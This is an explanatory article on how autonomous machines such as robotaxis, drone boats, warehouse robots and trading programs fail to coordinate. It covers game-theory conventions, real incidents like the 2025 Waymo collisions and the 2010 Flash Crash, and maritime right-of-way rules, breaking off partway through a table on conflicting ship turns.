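# How autonomous machines fail to coordinate, and how shared conventions prevent collisions

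## What a coordination failure is, and what a convention does about it

Driverless cars, delivery drones, satellites, ships and software agents share roads, airspace, orbits and networks, and they increasingly meet with no human deciding which one moves. A machine can be good at its own job and still handle these encounters badly, as when robotaxis block one another and none moves. A *coordination failure* is a bad outcome that occurs because agents who would all prefer to avoid it make incompatible choices. An agent is anything that picks its own actions, such as a driver, a ship's captain or a program. The usual remedy is a *convention*, a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because it expects the others to, even though another pattern would have worked as well or nearly as well. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both conventions.

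Coordination failure and convention are both ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two small games cover most of what matters here. Their payoffs represent what the machines' operators count as gains and losses, so the analysis applies even if the robots have no wishes of their own.

### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots approach each other head-on in a corridor. Each can keep to its own left or its own right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass each other cleanly. If one keeps left and the other right, they end up on the same side of the corridor and clash. Each robot scores 1 for a clean pass and 0 for a clash.

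When two robots meet and each picks a side at random, they clash half the time, since two of the four equally likely combinations are mismatches. Suppose instead that one supplier's fleet always keeps left and another's always keeps right. If both fleets work in the same building, robots from different fleets clash every time they meet, twice the rate for random choice. Testing either fleet alone would never reveal the problem, because robots from the same fleet never clash.

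An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. The corridor has one equilibrium where both robots keep left and another where both keep right, and the payoffs favour neither. Both tossing coins is also an equilibrium, but a worse one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, explains why having several equilibria makes a designer's job harder. In a two-player game of pure competition, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Games with a shared interest have many solutions that each work but are incompatible with one another. A corridor robot that doesn't know its partner's strategy can guarantee at most a 50% chance of success, which it gets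 by tossing a coin.

### Focal points

People often coordinate much better than they would by tossing coins. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked respondents where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. When asked to name "heads" or "tails" and match a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. Schelling admitted that his sample was unscientific, and its members lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may largely explain why so many chose Grand Central.

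Schelling called such an obvious answer a *focal point*. Without one, I go where I think you will go, which depends on where you think I will go, and so on without end. A focal point ends this regress if each person can see that it stands out and that the other sees this too. Being unique matters as much as being prominent. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

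This may not help machines much. Schelling said that prominence depends on the time, the place and who the people are. For example, only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular field. Two robots from different suppliers have no common culture unless somebody builds one in, and what stands out in one system's training may not stand out in the other's. Language models tuned to two countries' driving customs fail to clear a path for emergency vehicles for this reason. The corridor is also close to the worst case for this method because its two sides are mirror images, so neither is unique.

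### Lewis's definition of convention

Schelling's puzzles are one-off meetings, but the philosopher David Lewis studied problems that recur. In *Convention* (1969), he credited Schelling with the makings of the theory and began from eleven everyday cases, including choosing a side of the road and rowing a boat in rhythm. He defined a *coordination problem* as one in which the agents' interests mostly coincide and at least two combinations of choices are stable. A combination is stable in this sense if each agent would do strictly worse by departing from it alone, and nobody would be better off if any one agent, himself or another, had acted otherwise. Lewis's definition requires at least two such combinations because agents who understand the situation will usually find a single good one without a convention.

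Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how a population solves a recurrent problem of this kind. Members conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform provided that the others do. A different regularity could also have solved the problem. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The members need not have agreed to the convention. Lewis wanted his theory to cover language, which people clearly did not set up by discussing it.

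The definition excludes many behaviors that machines share. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, everyone eats and sleeps, but those are not conventions. Every robot likewise brakes before a wall, but it should do so whatever other robots do, whereas it should keep left only if the others do.

Lewis's telephone example is more useful for the rest of this subject than the driving one. Two people are cut off during a call. They are reconnected if exactly one rings back while the other waits, but stay cut off if both ring or neither does. The two must act differently, but Lewis's answer was to describe their actions so that both could follow the same rule. Under the rule "ring back if and only if you placed the original call", one rings and the other waits. An arbitrary but agreed difference used to assign roles in this way, such as a higher serial number, is called a *tie-break*.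 Without one, two identical callers have no way to choose different actions.

Once a convention exists, it tends to sustain itself. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* presents Lewis's argument that someone who expects others to follow the regularity has a motive to follow it too, which confirms their expectations of him. But the paper also notes that someone who starts driving in an unfamiliar country may find it hard to tell whether a given convention is in operation, or which one. Machines that meet for the first time always face this problem. Researchers use the term *zero-shot coordination* for coordinating at the first meeting with an agent one has never trained or practised with.

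### A gap wide enough for one

The corridor robots do not care which side they use. Things change when two machines reach a gap that only one can pass at a time, because each would rather be the one that goes. Give the game these payoffs, with machine A's first in each pair:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

In one simple equilibrium A goes and B waits, and in the other B goes and A waits. Two copies of the same program that see mirror images of the same scene have no basis for choosing different roles, so they can reach either equilibrium only by luck. Both copies go with the same probability, and the question is which probability is stable.

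Let *p* be the chance that the other machine goes. Going yields −100 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 101*p*. Waiting yields 0 if the other machine goes and −1 if it does not, an average of *p* − 1. If going had the higher average, both machines would go more often, and if waiting did, they would go less often. The balance is where the two averages are equal, so 102*p* = 2 and *p* = 2/102, or just under 2%. Game theorists call this the symmetric mixed equilibrium, "mixed" because each agent randomises.

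At that probability, both machines wait in (50/51)² of meetings, or about 96%. They collide in (1/51)², about 0.04%, or one meeting in 2,601. In the remaining 4% or so, one machine gets through while the other waits. The average payoff is −0.98 each, barely better than the −1 each would get if neither ever moved.

Raising the penalty for a collision makes standoffs more common. If the payoff for a collision changes from −100 to −10,000, each machine's chance of going falls to 2 in 10,002. Collisions drop to about one in 25 million meetings, and standoffs rise to 99.96% of meetings. A designer who responds to a crash by raising this penalty for every machine will get the same result, unless something else distinguishes the machines from each other.

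### A signal that both can see

A traffic light distinguishes the two machines by showing green to one and red to the other, with each getting green equally often. The machine with the green light goes and the other waits, so one of them gets through the gap every time they meet.

| Behaviour | Collision | Standoff | One passes | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go | 100% | 0 | 0 | −100 |
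| Each tosses a fair coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | −25 |
| Both always wait | 0 | 100% | 0 | −1 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 0.04% | 96% | 4% | −0.98 |
| Both obey the light | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 |

The light needs no police officer to enforce it, because neither machine gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys. If a machine has green, the other has red and will wait, so going yields 1 and waiting yields −1. If a machine has red, the other is about to go, so waiting yields 0 and going yields −100.

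The mathematician Robert Aumann developed the general idea. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses an action using a random device, usually assumed to be a coin flip or a roulette wheel. In *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, Aumann (1974) allowed the players' devices to be connected. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gave a tidier version, in which a combination of actions is drawn at random and each player receives its own part as a suggestion. The result is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by deviating from its suggestion while the others follow theirs. Players using ordinary mixed strategies each observe a separate random event, whereas correlation allows these events to be linked, as at a traffic light, where all the players observe the same event.

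The suggestions can do more than alternate between the existing equilibria. In one of Aumann's examples, two players each choose to yield or push. Both get 6 if both yield and nothing if both push; if only one pushes, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Independent mixing earns them 4⅔ each. A device could instead pick with equal chances among "both yield", "first pushes" and "second pushes", and tell each player only its own part. A player told to yield cannot know whether the other will push. Yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and pushing is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the player obeys. A player told to push knows that the other will yield, so it pushes and gets 7. Each player averages 5, and both benefit from knowing only their own part. In the gap game, the players gain nothing when both wait, so private suggestions offer no such benefit and a light visible to everybody works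 as well as any device could.

Lewis observed that an agent has decisive reason to do its part only if it is sufficiently confident that the others will do theirs, and that the payoffs determine how much confidence is sufficient. In the corridor, anything over 50% is enough. At the gap, a machine with a green light should go only if it is more than 50/51 (about 98%) sure that the other will stop, while a machine with a red light needs hardly any trust to obey it. So when a convention at a dangerous crossing is new, or one party's software is unfamiliar, machines will probably sit at green lights. Evidence from people is fairly encouraging. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a retrospective on the 1974 paper, report that a vast majority of laboratory subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to say exactly why.

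Any fact that both agents can observe can replace the light as the signal, such as which of them came from the right or which has the higher serial number. A *right of way* is a rule that uses how two agents meet to decide which may proceed and which must yield. It works only if both agents read the fact the same way. Under the rule "first to arrive goes", both machines go if each one's sensors show that it arrived first, and both wait if each one's sensors show that the other did. Either way, they end up with one of the bad outcomes in the table, even though the rule itself is sound.

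### Coordination failure and conflict

A machine stuck at a gap can look the same as one competing for it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the agents' objectives. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour. *Conflict*, in their broad usage, is any outcome among agents with partly differing objectives when another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Members of a team that wins or loses together share an objective, but two agents who want a prize that only one can win do not.

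The corridor is a clear case of miscoordination, but the gap is harder to classify. Each machine prefers to go first, so their interests differ, and a standoff is worse for both than letting either one through. Taken literally, that makes the gap a conflict. Yet Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous cars on the same road as having nearly identical goals, because a collision would harm them far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit them. The payoffs give some support to both descriptions, since one unit is at stake in who goes first and about a hundred in whether they collide. Right of way is therefore mostly a coordination problem, with a small conflict over who goes first, so standoffs and collisions at the gap still count as coordination failures by the definition given at the outset.

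Even a small conflict of interest affects which remedies work. When interests coincide, one agent can announce what it will do and the others can adapt, since nobody has a reason to lie. At the gap, whoever first announces "I am going" gains an advantage. Schelling described the advantage of committing before the other player, and the stalemate that follows if both commit by mistake, which would be a crash with the payoffs above. He also pointed out that being unable to receive messages can help. If a person announces where he is waiting and adds that his receiver is broken, the other has no choice but to walk the whole way. A vehicle that visibly never yields has the same advantage over every cautious vehicle it meets.

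Schelling tested how well people coordinate when their interests partly conflict by having them play heads-or-tails with unequal prizes. If both players said heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed, and a mismatch paid nothing. Players choosing at random would match half the time and expect $1.25 each. In his sample, 16 of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though matching on tails would have paid them more. Paired at random, these players would match about 58% of the time, which is better than chance but well below the rate when the prizes were equal. If everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything. A later experiment, summarised by the American Economic Association, gave mixed results. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disk and held on until one retreated just before a 90-second buzzer.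 In one layout, though, the focal point did seem to matter, as the player it favoured averaged 10% more money than the other over 72 matches.

So a convention for the gap, unlike one for the corridor, has to be one that the disadvantaged party will accept. A fair light achieves this by letting the loser of one meeting win another. A rule that always made the same fleet wait would still be an equilibrium, since waiting is better than crashing, but the fleet's owner would have a lasting reason to get the rule changed. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, while conflict may get worse with the same improvements.

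### Avoiding harm and making progress

A collision and a standoff are both coordination failures, but standoffs are easy to overlook because they cause no damage. A machine that stops whenever it meets another and stays stopped avoids harm, but it doesn't make the progress it was built to make. If we count only collisions, the "both always wait" row of the table has a perfect score, the same as the traffic light.

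Universal waiting is also unstable. If every other machine always waits, a machine that always goes gets 1 at each meeting, and the machine that waits for it gets 0 instead of −1. A fleet that always goes therefore looks successful by any measure until it meets another fleet that does the same.

The one-shot game also understates the harm of a standoff, because it ends after one round. Real machines that have both waited still face the same choice a second later. Suppose that each machine loses 1 for every second of mutual waiting and that the game repeats until somebody moves. Let *V* be the value of still being stuck. Going is worth 1 − 101*p*, as before, and waiting is now worth (1 − *p*)(*V* − 1), because the machine loses 1 and remains stuck unless the other moves. Setting both equal to *V* gives *p*² = 1/101, so each machine now goes with a probability of about 10% every second instead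 of 2% once. Standoffs clear in about five seconds on average, and roughly 5% of meetings end in a collision, against 0.04% before. The 5% figure is not a forecast, because real vehicles can see each other start to move and can brake. But it is higher because the losses from waiting add up, as they do every second for a real machine that cannot make progress.

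## How machines have collided, frozen and amplified one another

Robotaxis, delivery robots, drone boats, warehouse robots and trading programs have all interfered with one another in real use. Some of these incidents closely match the gap game. In others, one machine was faulty or misread its surroundings, and a rule about who yields would not have helped.

One way to tell a coordination failure from a fault in a single machine is to ask whether each machine's choice would have been fine if the other had chosen differently. If two cars back out of neighbouring parking spaces at the same moment and touch, either could have left safely while the other waited, so they lacked a way to settle which one waits. If a car stops in the road because its software has crashed, it is in a bad place whatever the other cars do, and the remedy is to fix the software.

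By this test, many machines failing at once may not be a coordination failure. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists several faults within a single machine or fleet. A malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke.

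A San Francisco power cut in December 2025 is a less clear example of machines failing to coordinate. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes traffic lights going dark at major intersections and Waymos stopping in the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars had lost the signal that normally settles who goes, but they may have been waiting for a working light rather than for one another.

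### Collisions at low speed

The best-documented crash between two robotaxis happened in a Phoenix car park in July 2025. Waymo had to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the company's account. Car A backed out of its space, stopped, and prepared to pull forward and to the left. While it stood still, car B began backing out of the space on A's left. Car A then drove forward while B was still reversing, and A's front left corner hit B's right side. Both cars were driving themselves, and both were towed away. Waymo gave the speed as 5 mph and reported no injuries.

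The public version of the report omits the exact day and place, but the details fit a video from Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport. Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* describes one car's front driver-side panel resting against the other's front passenger door. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Two Waymo Robotaxis Crash Into Each Other*, dates the collision to 30 June, while LatestLY gives 30 July and cites a statement from Waymo. Teslarati says it happened on a Wednesday, which fits only the July date, so July is almost certainly right.

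At least two rules could have prevented this crash. Under "first out of its space goes first", car B would have waited until car A had left. Under "never pull into the path of a moving car", car A would have waited for B to finish reversing. Either rule works if both cars follow it, but they collide if A follows the first and B relies on the second. We don't know whether this happened. One car may have failed to detect the other, which would be a sensing fault. LatestLY reported only that Waymo was investigating.

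Two more Waymos touched in a San Francisco dead end on Saturday 6 December 2025. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that two empty cars made minor contact at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested street. Landymore's *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo* adds that, according to Waymo, both were trying to turn round. A third Waymo stopped a short distance away, apparently after sensing the other two, KGO reported in *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). The third car blocked a man who had just driven out of his garage. Waymo staff eventually drove the cars back to the depot.

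In a multi-point turn a car sweeps across the whole street several times, so a dead end has room for only one such turn at a time. The cars probably lacked a rule for which one turns first and where the other waits. The evidence is weaker than for Phoenix, because the bystander's video begins after the contact and Waymo did not describe the order of the moves. The third car stopped, which was safe but helped block the street.

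Both crashes involved only cars from a single company's fleet. Sharing a program is enough to prevent clashes in the corridor game, but cars that must take turns also need a tie-break. An owner is well placed to add one, since it could number its cars or let them exchange plans. If Waymo had such a rule, it either did not cover these manoeuvres or did not work in them. Landymore also mentions Waymos, again with no competitor's software involved, gathering in parking lots and honking all night as they struggled to squeeze past each other.

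When machines belong to different companies, their status on the road can be unclear. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo turning right in West Hollywood hit a sidewalk delivery robot from Serve Robotics. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot crosses the street, reaches the kerb, backs up a little to correct itself and heads for the ramp. According to Waymo, the robot paused at the kerb and then drove into the turning lane just as the car entered the intersection. The car braked hard and hit the robot at 4 mph. The two machines stayed locked together for a minute and then left undamaged.

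Waymo told TechCrunch that its system had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, and that its cars take more care around children and pedestrians. Traffic rules clearly cover people on crossings, but may not clearly cover small robots. One possible explanation for the collision is that Serve expected cars to treat its robot like a pedestrian, while Waymo's software treated it like an object. In that case, the two machines could have collided even if both had seen the scene accurately. The person who posted the video said that the robot had run a red light, but the footage does not make this clear. A human was also involved, because Serve has remote supervisors control its robots at intersections. The two companies said afterwards that they were in touch about avoiding a repeat.

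### Drone boats and warehouse robots

A more violent collision happened off California in July 2025, during a US Navy test of autonomous boats from rival manufacturers. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software problem, another struck its starboard side and vaulted over its deck into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and The Maritime Executive judged from the footage that a BlackSea GARC had hit a drifting Saronic Corsair (*New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California*, 2025).

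The gap game does not describe this crash, because the stalled boat had no decision to make. The moving boat needed to detect the obstacle or receive a warning, and apparently neither happened in time. Reuters' only source on the cause, who asked for anonymity, blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other companies. If that is right, the coordination failure was partly inside a single boat. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. After the crash, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

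The same source gave the same explanation for an accident a few weeks earlier, when a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's more specific account, a person sent a command that turned the engine on by mistake.

The costliest physical collision among these cases happened at Erith, in south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado runs robots across a warehouse grid to assemble orders. On 16 July 2021 three of them collided and started a fire. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that fifteen fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended, and that about 800 staff had already left the building. The brigade took more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre*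 (2021), the fire injured no one and damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was operating again two days later. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* puts the site's capacity at up to 150,000 orders a week, so even a short stoppage affected many customers.

Ocado did not say in its statement why the robots collided. Two robots may have received crossing paths, which would be a coordination failure, or one may have broken down in front of the others. An electrical fault started the larger fire that destroyed Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019. The Erith case shows that a minor collision can do far more damage than the impact itself if the machines can catch fire and stand close together.

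### Standoffs on city streets

On 25 October 2026, three companies' robotaxis blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. World Journal, in *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?"), describes the scene from a bystander's video. A Tesla Cybercab and a Waymo were heading the same way, and the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Waymo took the middle of the road and met a Zoox coming towards it. The Zoox gradually reversed until a parked car behind it blocked its way. The Waymo kept edging forward, although it seemed to have space to pass.

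Other accounts differ. In *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports that the Cybercab tried to reverse, according to the person who filmed the scene. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* mentions no reversing, only that the Waymo went round a stopped Cybercab and then met the Zoox. In all three accounts, the Waymo pressed forward. It is also unclear how long the jam lasted, because the video ends before the cars get free.

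If World Journal is right about the Zoox, one car gave way and the other advanced, which is how the gap game is supposed to end. The cars still got stuck because the one that gave way had nowhere to go and the other followed too closely to use the space beside it. A rule for such streets would therefore have to require a car with room to move to yield, and the other to hold back until the way is clear.

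快科技 argues that the deeper problem is that the companies' cars cannot communicate or negotiate priority with one another. A message from the Zoox that it could not reverse any further might well have helped. Commenters on the video guessed instead that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was following it like ordinary traffic. If they are right, a better rule about priority would not have been enough. None of the accounts includes an explanation from any of the companies.

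About a week later, a passenger posted photographs of another Austin standoff, in which his Cybercab was trapped between two Waymos. He said that one Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car, while the other came up behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) includes no account from either company. If the passenger's account is correct, one car broke an existing convention about which side of the road to use, and the others then had no quick way to clear the standoff.

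Two Waymos also appeared to block each other in Miami Beach in 2026. Miami New Times describes a 21-second clip in which both sit motionless at an intersection near Fifth Street and Alton Road while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one turns right. The person filming assumed that the cars could not work out who should go. That may be right, but the clip is too short to rule out that one was waiting for a pedestrian or a light. The date is also uncertain, and Waymo did not immediately comment. If each car was waiting for the other, they lacked a rule for deciding which should go first, and the harm was a short delay.

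Miami New Times also mentions two longer blockages, each caused by a single Waymo. One held up at least a dozen cars on a causeway. The other stopped diagonally across a ramp at the edge of its service area and trapped its passenger for 45 minutes. No rule between robotaxis would have cleared these blockages, because no second robotaxi was involved, though they look much like standoffs to the drivers behind.

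### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour as trading programs at many firms reacted to one another. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog Can Turtles Fly reprints their summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

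Markets were already nervous about European debt. The main events took place in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. the value of buy orders waiting in that market had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold the 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had used some manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

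High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly but hold few contracts at once, probably bought the first batches. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 to 2:44. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. The E-Mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

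A simple model, which is not part of the regulators' analysis, shows why the 9% rule was risky. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before it reaches someone who keeps it, and unrelated trading adds *b* contracts a minute. Each minute the program sells 9% of *b*, plus 9% of *k* times what it sold the minute before. If *k* is 1, its sales settle at about 0.1*b* a minute. If *k* is 10, they settle at 0.9*b*, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. If *k* exceeds about 11 (1/0.09), sales grow every minute until something else stops them. The rule used volume as a measure of demand, but the fast traders produced volume by passing contracts around.

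At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, at more than twice the earlier pace, while prices were climbing. The size of the sale therefore cannot explain the fall by itself. Whether anyone was willing to buy mattered just as much. Chilton (2010), then a member of the futures commission, also concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

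Individual shares then had their own crisis. At many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff had to check whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. Some firms resumed cautiously, and a significant number withdrew. Sell orders kept arriving, including small investors' orders triggered by the falling prices. Some could be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that firms post when they do not want to trade. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, some at a penny or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, and by 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

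The exchange's pause helped the E-Mini market because it applied to every trader, so buyers lost nothing by waiting and had time to come back. In the other market, the firms' individual pauses did harm. Each was a sensible precaution for a firm acting alone, but together they removed buyers while sellers carried on. These separate pauses are the part of the Flash Crash that best fits the definition of a coordination failure, since a firm has much less reason to withdraw if it expects the others to stay. The high-frequency traders are harder to classify because each wanted to sell its contracts before the price fell further, so their interests also conflicted.

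The evidence that the exchange's pause helped comes from one episode with no comparison, and the market might have turned anyway. But the timing is striking, and an advisory committee to the two regulators later judged that the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's warning that five seconds could be too short if big news were driving prices. By then, the Securities and Exchange Commission had announced automatic trading pauses, known as circuit breakers, for every share in the S&P 500. Only the futures market had used a common pause of this kind on the afternoon of the crash.

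### How often this happens

The recorded harm from robotaxis and delivery robots failing to coordinate on US roads is very small. None of the accounts above mentions an injury. The worst damage was in Phoenix, where two cars needed towing, and the other cases took up people's time. By comparison, the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people.

Nobody appears to publish a total of crashes between two automated vehicles. NHTSA requires companies to report certain collisions, and two of Waymo's reports clearly involve a pair of its own cars. One is the Phoenix crash. In the other, which Waymo (2025) mentions in notes on its safety data, one of the cars was parked, so only one machine was making decisions. There may have been more such crashes. Waymo reported the Phoenix crash because a vehicle was towed, and a minor collision after which staff drive both cars away may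 be less likely to appear in the reports. Even so, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and a serious crash between two of its cars would have been hard to hide.

An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). This is good evidence about overall safety but little evidence about how robotaxis handle one another, because most of the vehicles they meet still have human drivers.

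Standoffs are harder to count than crashes. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that blocked intersections and delays to emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data, which cover collisions. In one case it cites, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Only one Waymo was involved, so this was not a coordination failure, but two cars waiting for each other in the same place would also have blocked the ambulance. Most of what is known about standoffs comes from videos taken by bystanders, who are more likely to post the funny ones.

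Near misses become public even more haphazardly. Tesla has released videos of its robotaxis braking for other companies' cars, and Infobae describes two of them. In one, a Waymo makes a wide right turn and partly enters the Tesla's lane. In the other, a car from the robotaxi company Avride merges too close at night. In both cases, the Tesla's braking was enough to prevent a collision. But Tesla chose the clips to promote its safety record, and they don't show how often such encounters happen or how often the Tesla is the car that intrudes.

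The small numbers partly reflect how seldom robotaxis have met so far. If 250 cars from one company and 100 from another share the same streets, there are 25,000 possible cross-company pairs. Doubling both fleets raises that to 100,000. If each pair is as likely to meet as before, meetings quadruple while miles driven only double, so failures per mile would rise even if the failure rate per meeting stayed constant. Fleets are growing quickly. 快科技 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars, and Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service passed 1,000 registered vehicles across Texas in late October 2026. To measure the failure rate per meeting, researchers would need to know how many times robotaxis meet, but companies publish miles instead.

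## Rules about who yields: ships and cars

Two copies of one program could take different roles at the gap only by luck. A right-of-way rule assigns the roles instead. Suppose both copies follow the rule "if the other machine is on your right, wait". When their paths cross, only one machine has the other on its right, so that machine waits and the other goes, without any message between them.

Ships and cars both have rules about who yields, designed for human captains and drivers. Machines have trouble applying the wording when two paths barely cross or three vehicles arrive together. The wording also relies in places on the judgement of an experienced captain or driver.

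### The collision regulations of 1972

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea bind ships of every country that has ratified them. Governments agreed on the present version in 1972, but most of its content was older. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the rules for overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters were substantially unchanged. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* prints the text.

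Rule 14 covers two power-driven ships that meet head-on, or nearly so, with a risk of collision. Each turns to starboard (right), so they pass port to port (left side to left side). Both ships do the same thing, as in the corridor game, and neither has priority.

Rule 15 covers crossing ships and works like the gap game. The ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other. Each ship carries a red light on its port side and a green one on its starboard side, so at night the crew that has to yield sees red and the other crew sees green.

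Rule 17 requires the ship that does not yield, known as the stand-on ship, to hold its course and speed, because the give-way ship plans its turn around them. Like a machine with a green light at the gap, the stand-on ship can't be certain that the other will yield. It may therefore act alone once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way, and it must act once the other ship could no longer prevent a collision by itself. If it acts early, it should not turn to port for a ship on its port side, because that ship has probably begun a late turn to starboard and the two turns would bring them together.

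Rule 19 applies when ships cannot see one another in fog, and it does not designate a give-way or stand-on ship. If a ship detects another by radar alone and a close pass is developing, it must take avoiding action in ample time, whichever side the other ship is on. So far as possible, it should not turn to port for a ship ahead of its beam (the line straight out from its sides) unless it is overtaking that ship.

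Ships follow different rules depending on whether one "can be observed visually" from the other. For autonomous ships, that could depend on the quality of their cameras. In drizzle, a stand-on ship with poor cameras might follow Rule 19 and slow down, while a give-way ship with better cameras manoeuvres as if the stand-on ship will hold its speed.

### Two reasonable turns that cancel

Rule 14 applies when the other ship is "ahead or nearly ahead". The rule doesn't specify an angle, so the engineers who program an autonomous ship have to choose one, and two teams may choose different angles.

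Suppose ship A steams north and ship B steams south, both at 15 knots, with B on a parallel track 0.35 nautical miles (about 650 metres) to the east. When B is 4 nautical miles further north than A, each ship has the other 5° to the right of its bow. Both programs count this as a risk of collision, even though the ships would pass 650 metres apart if neither turned. That is sensible, because Rule 7 requires a ship to assume a risk if there is any doubt.

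A's program treats anything within 6° of straight ahead as head-on, so A turns 30° to starboard, towards the east. B's program uses a limit of 4° and classifies the encounter as crossing. Since A is on B's starboard side, B has to keep out of the way without passing ahead of A. A starboard turn would take B across A's bow, so B turns 20° to port, also towards the east. The table gives the closest approach for each combination, assuming for simplicity that ships turn instantly and keep their speed.

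| Ship A | Ship B | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 0.35 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Holds course | 0.7 |
| Holds course | Turns 20° to port | 1.0 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Turns 20° to starboard | 1.4 |
| Turns 30° to starboard | Turns 20° to port | 0 |

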